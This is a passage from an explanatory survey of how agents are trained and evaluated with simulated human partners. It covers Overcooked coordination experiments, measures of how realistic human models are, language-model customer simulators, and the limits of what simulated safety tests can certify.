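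The agent gets no practice with anything the human model never does, and it may learn to rely on the model's quirks.

### Five kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | What it remembers | Whether it reacts to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Usually nothing | A formula for following the car ahead does; a hand movement computed in advance does not |
| Imitation of recorded people | Usually nothing, sometimes the last second or so | Yes, if the agent is part of its input, but it has only seen how people reacted to whoever was in the recordings |
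| A population of trained partners | At most the current episode | Yes, but each partner has stopped learning |
| A generative model of partners | At most the current episode | Yes, within the range of styles it has learned |
| A language model playing a person | Whatever its prompt contains | Yes, often too helpfully |

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes two ways to build a population of simulated partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains several agents, each with copies of itself, and keeps versions from different points in training, so the population includes both beginners and experts. CoMeDi looks for agents that do badly together, because they have probably found different ways of doing the task. The paper's own method trains a generative model that can produce new partners, then adjusts it with a small amount of human data. *Improving Human-AI Coordination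 through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines such a model with adversarial training, which looks for partners that the agent finds difficult.

Stand-ins usually start every episode afresh. The air hockey striker described earlier, which changed its aim after each meeting, is an exception.

### The Overcooked experiment

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses Overcooked, the soup-making game mentioned earlier, to test how well agents work with people. The two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for serving it. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other, and in one kitchen neither cook can make soup alone.

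Agents trained with copies of themselves, a method called *self-play*, have beaten the best human players at Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that cooperation is different because the agent depends on its partner. In their example, an agent in a competitive game expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake, but in the cooperative version it expects 8 and gets 1 when its partner makes one.

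For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and used half of the recordings to train an imitation model, which chose each move from the current positions of the cooks and objects. They then trained an agent with this model as the other cook. They used the other half to train a second imitation model, which served as a simulated person in tests.

The imitation models sometimes kept repeating a useless move, such as walking into the other cook. The researchers fixed this by making a model move at random after three steps in the same place, which technically gave it a short memory. Planning agents had a similar problem when the researchers removed all randomness from the human models. If neither cook remembers anything or acts at random, the first repeated state starts a loop that lasts for the rest of the game.

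Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated person. The researchers then tested three types of agent with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type. The agent trained with the imitation model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than self-play agents (p = 0.01) and agents trained in a small population (p < 0.01).

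The agent trained with the imitation model had a smaller advantage over self-play agents with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapted. Some self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. The imitation model could not learn to do this, so the simulated test probably made the self-play agents look worse than they were. For the same reason, an agent trained with the imitation model could not learn to use people's ability to adapt. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they treated human behaviour as fixed, "preserving the Markov assumption", and suggest using recurrent networks or explicitly modelling how people learn.

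The researchers also left out 41 games because the recording was faulty or the person was not trying to cooperate. Many people had deliberately got in the agent's way, apparently to see when it would fail. With these games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but a safety test needs to include people who test a robot's limits.

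Later work found other gaps in the imitation models. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how players divided the work, using each player's share of the onions placed and soups served. The models covered only part of the range seen in people, so tests with them cannot fully compare training methods. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from one episode to the next as they developed shared strategies. A simulated player that starts every episode afresh cannot improve in this way.

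### Varying the partners or the kitchens

Population methods vary the partner to keep agents from learning conventions that fail with new partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the environment instead. In its simplest test, two agents must reach two green squares, one each. If the squares never move, two copies of an agent can learn that one always goes up and the other always goes down, which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, no such convention works for long.

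For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and trained an agent with copies of itself in a stream of them. The agent never trained in the five original kitchens. On 100 other new kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

Eighty people then played in two of the original kitchens. The agent trained in many kitchens scored significantly higher than the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than one trained by E3T, which had practised in those two kitchens with a partner that sometimes acted at random. However, people rated the agent trained in many kitchens as the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it collided with them least often, so a developer who chose by score alone would have picked an agent that ran into people more.

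Training agents with copies of themselves in varied layouts does not always prepare them for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with two goals, where both agents must stop at the same one. Agents trained with copies of themselves still formed conventions, even though the layouts varied. With a new partner in a new layout, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied layouts.

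The combined method trains a population of partners across many layouts, then freezes them and trains a new agent with them. The new agent's recurrent network is also trained to predict the next state, and in a shared kitchen, predicting it well requires anticipating what the partner will do. The network's memory came to reflect the partner's skill, although nobody had labelled the partners by skill.

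With 73 people in the same two kitchens, this agent scored significantly higher than all five alternatives, including the agent trained only on varied kitchens. The comparison did not include E3T, which had the highest score with people in Jha and colleagues' study. This result is good evidence that an agent with a memory can learn to adapt to a person within a game. But its training partners had stopped learning before it met them, so it had no practice with people who change in response to it.

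*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents generally scored lower with the 40 people in its study than with other agents. It attributes this to differences in how much the participants had played Overcooked.

### Realistic models and useful ones

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) used two simulated tasks to test whether a more realistic human model is necessarily a better training partner.

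In the first task, a car drove among other vehicles on a three-lane motorway and earned reward for driving fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. The human models came from highD, a set of about 110,000 vehicle paths filmed by drones over German motorways. Three models combined standard formulas for following cars and changing lanes, three were networks that imitated recorded drivers, and two accelerated and steered at random for comparison.

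In the second task, a robot hand had to come within 20 centimetres of the hand of a person passing it an object. Six models simulated the person, based on 1,281 recorded movements in the handover@RPL dataset. Three generated the whole movement in advance and did not respond to the robot. The other three were networks that generated each step of the movement from the recent positions of both hands.

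The researchers fitted every model twice, on separate recordings, to get one version for training and one for testing. They trained three policies with each training version and tested each policy with every test version for the same task. They measured a model's usefulness by the average reward its policies earned across these tests.

They then compared usefulness with common measures of realism. *Fréchet distance* measures how much the distributions of generated and recorded movements differ. *Density* measures how closely the generated movements cluster around recorded ones, and *coverage* measures how much of the recorded range they reach. Two more measure whether the generated movements vary as much as the real ones. *KL divergence* compares features such as speed or the gap to the car ahead.

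Suppose a developer trains with whichever model a measure rates as most realistic. The resulting loss is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

where R is a model's usefulness. A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the most useful model, and 1 means that it picked the least useful. The ranges in the table come from different ways of summarising the movements before comparing them.

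| Measure of realism | Regret, motorway | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Coverage | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Difference in average spread | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Difference in closest matches | 0.00 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| KL divergence, averaged over features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No measure was reliable in both tasks. Averaged KL divergence picked the best training partner on the motorway and the worst one for handovers.

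On the motorway, the measure rated a simple imitation network as the most realistic because it matched people's typical speeds and gaps. The network had a crash rate of 63% and left the road at a rate of 75%, while the cars that followed formulas almost never crashed. For handovers, the measure selected a model that ignored the robot. Ignoring the robot does not by itself explain the poor result, because another model that did so was nearly as useful as the best one.

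Training with the same type of model used in the test did not always give the best result either. When the other cars followed a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, a policy trained with that formula earned 26.9 on average, but policies trained with five of the other models all earned more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that badly behaved drivers gave the agent useful practice with difficult situations. Difficulty alone was not enough, since training with the random drivers worked poorly even though they crashed more often.

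In principle, unlimited training in the true environment would produce a policy that no other could beat there. The result applies to limited training, in this case 40,000 steps on the motorway. The training and test versions also came from different recordings, so even the matching policy did not train on exactly the distribution it faced in the test. The finding still matters in practice because developers always have limited training and imperfect data. It does not show which models would produce the safest policies around people, because nobody tested the policies with people and the results are average rewards, not collision rates.

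The study's formal model has people choose their actions from the current state alone:

$$a^{\text{human}}_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Some of the networks received slightly more input than this. One driver model used four past steps, covering 0.8 seconds, and the handover networks used five frames, covering 0.2 seconds. None could represent a driver who stays cautious because the agent cut in 20 seconds earlier. The study therefore does not show whether a partner with a longer memory would be more useful for training, or whether the measures of realism would detect that memory.

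At least one of these measures could completely miss how a person responds to the robot. In the doorway trial, the real person steps in 14% of the time overall, but half the time after the robot waits. A simulated person who steps in at random 14% of the time has the same overall rate, so the KL divergence for that feature is zero, even though the simulated person doesn't respond to the robot's waiting.

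### Language models in place of people

A language model can simulate a person without new recordings of people. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tried this in a stag hunt, a game where two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch a stag together, or 1 point for catching a hare alone. They gave language models the distances between hunters and animals in 15 situations and asked which animal to go for.

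Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, agreed with expert judges 80% of the time, while ordinary participants agreed with them only 53% of the time. This shows that the model resembled experts more than ordinary people, although Justus and Baber present it as support for using language models as human proxies. Telling a model to be cautious or daring changed its choices, so a designer could use such instructions to create a variety of partners. The designer would still need data on people to know how common each type should be.

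In another test, the language models moved step by step, and their paths looked similar to those of 10 people. Each prompt described only the current positions, so a model could not react to its partner's earlier decision to abandon it for a hare. Justus and Baber have not yet trained an agent with these proxies, and they note that a single small grid may not represent more complex tasks.

Language models that play customers usually see the whole conversation, but they do not react to it as people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in a test of airline and shop assistants. They then measured how closely 31 language-model simulators matched these people in behaviour, task success and ratings, on a combined scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of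 people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. This made the task easier, so assistants succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Four models built specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, all lower than the best general models' scores.

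The history of a conversation affects how a customer responds to an error. A real customer who has already corrected a chatbot twice may get angry or give up. A chatbot trained with patient simulated customers gets little practice with these reactions, even though those customers have a complete record of the conversation.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared customers simulated by language models with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations overestimated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a simulated test could miss problems that affect these groups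 most.

### Where real people come in

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, propose involving people throughout a robot's training. Their framework has three stages, which they compare to a child growing up:

- In *safe exploration*, the robot learns about its surroundings while a person watches, answers its questions and intervenes before it does something dangerous.
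- In *safety value alignment*, people teach it what they consider safe through demonstrations, ratings or corrections.
- In *safe collaboration*, it works with people on a shared task.

Robots and people inform each other at every stage. A robot might explain a decision or hesitate visibly when it is unsure, which helps people judge when to step in. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that people's feedback depends on the robot's current policy. If a robot improves, a person may start to criticise movements they used to accept, so old feedback can mislead the robot.

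Gu and colleagues propose the framework but do not report an experiment that takes a robot through all three stages. The open problems they list include wrong or malicious feedback from people and the amount of human time needed. To reduce that time, they suggest large datasets, simulations and mixed reality, where real people interact with virtual robots. Mixed reality would let an agent interact with people who remember and adapt, without any risk of a collision. But headsets can cause motion sickness and fatigue, which may change how people behave.

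### What a simulated test can certify

A test with simulated people can estimate how often an agent fails with them. The estimate applies to real people only if the simulated people behave as real people would in the situations that this agent creates.

Suppose that after every possible history, the stand-in's probability of any set of actions differs from the real person's by at most ε. At each step, one can then match the two so that they act differently with probability at most ε. Over T steps, they differ at some point with probability at most Tε. If everything else in the simulation is correct, then

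$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{accident}) \le P_{\text{simulated}}(\text{accident}) + T\varepsilon$$

The recent Overcooked tests lasted 200 steps. Keeping the added term below 1% over that time would require an ε of at most 0.00005, far below the error of any human model described here. Errors often cancel out, so the true difference may be much smaller, but a developer can't assume this.

The bound also requires the stand-in to be accurate after every history. The stand-in that steps in 14% of the time, for example, is wrong by 0.04 after the robot goes and by 0.36 after it waits. A stand-in that fits recordings made with one policy may not fit people's behaviour under another, as with the engineer's estimates earlier, so developers need at least some recordings of people with the new policy.

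A simulated test is more useful for finding faults. If an agent hits a simulated pedestrian who behaved in a way that a real one might, the agent has a fault, however rare that behaviour is. The simulated people don't have to appear in realistic proportions, so designers can add people who panic, hold grudges or test the robot's limits. Designers still have to check that each failure could happen in reality, because a simulated driver who swerves off the road for no reason may cause a crash that no agent could avoid.

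Tests with real people have limits too. If an agent has no accident with 73 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% per person. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each person spent only 200 steps with each agent, so the results provide little evidence about how people behave after weeks with the same one. A developer can also test people for memory, much as an engineer can test an agent, by randomly varying the robot's behavior at a first meeting and then putting everyone in the same situation at a second. In the doorway example, detecting the difference between 50% and 10% would take far fewer people than measuring the rate of a rare accident.
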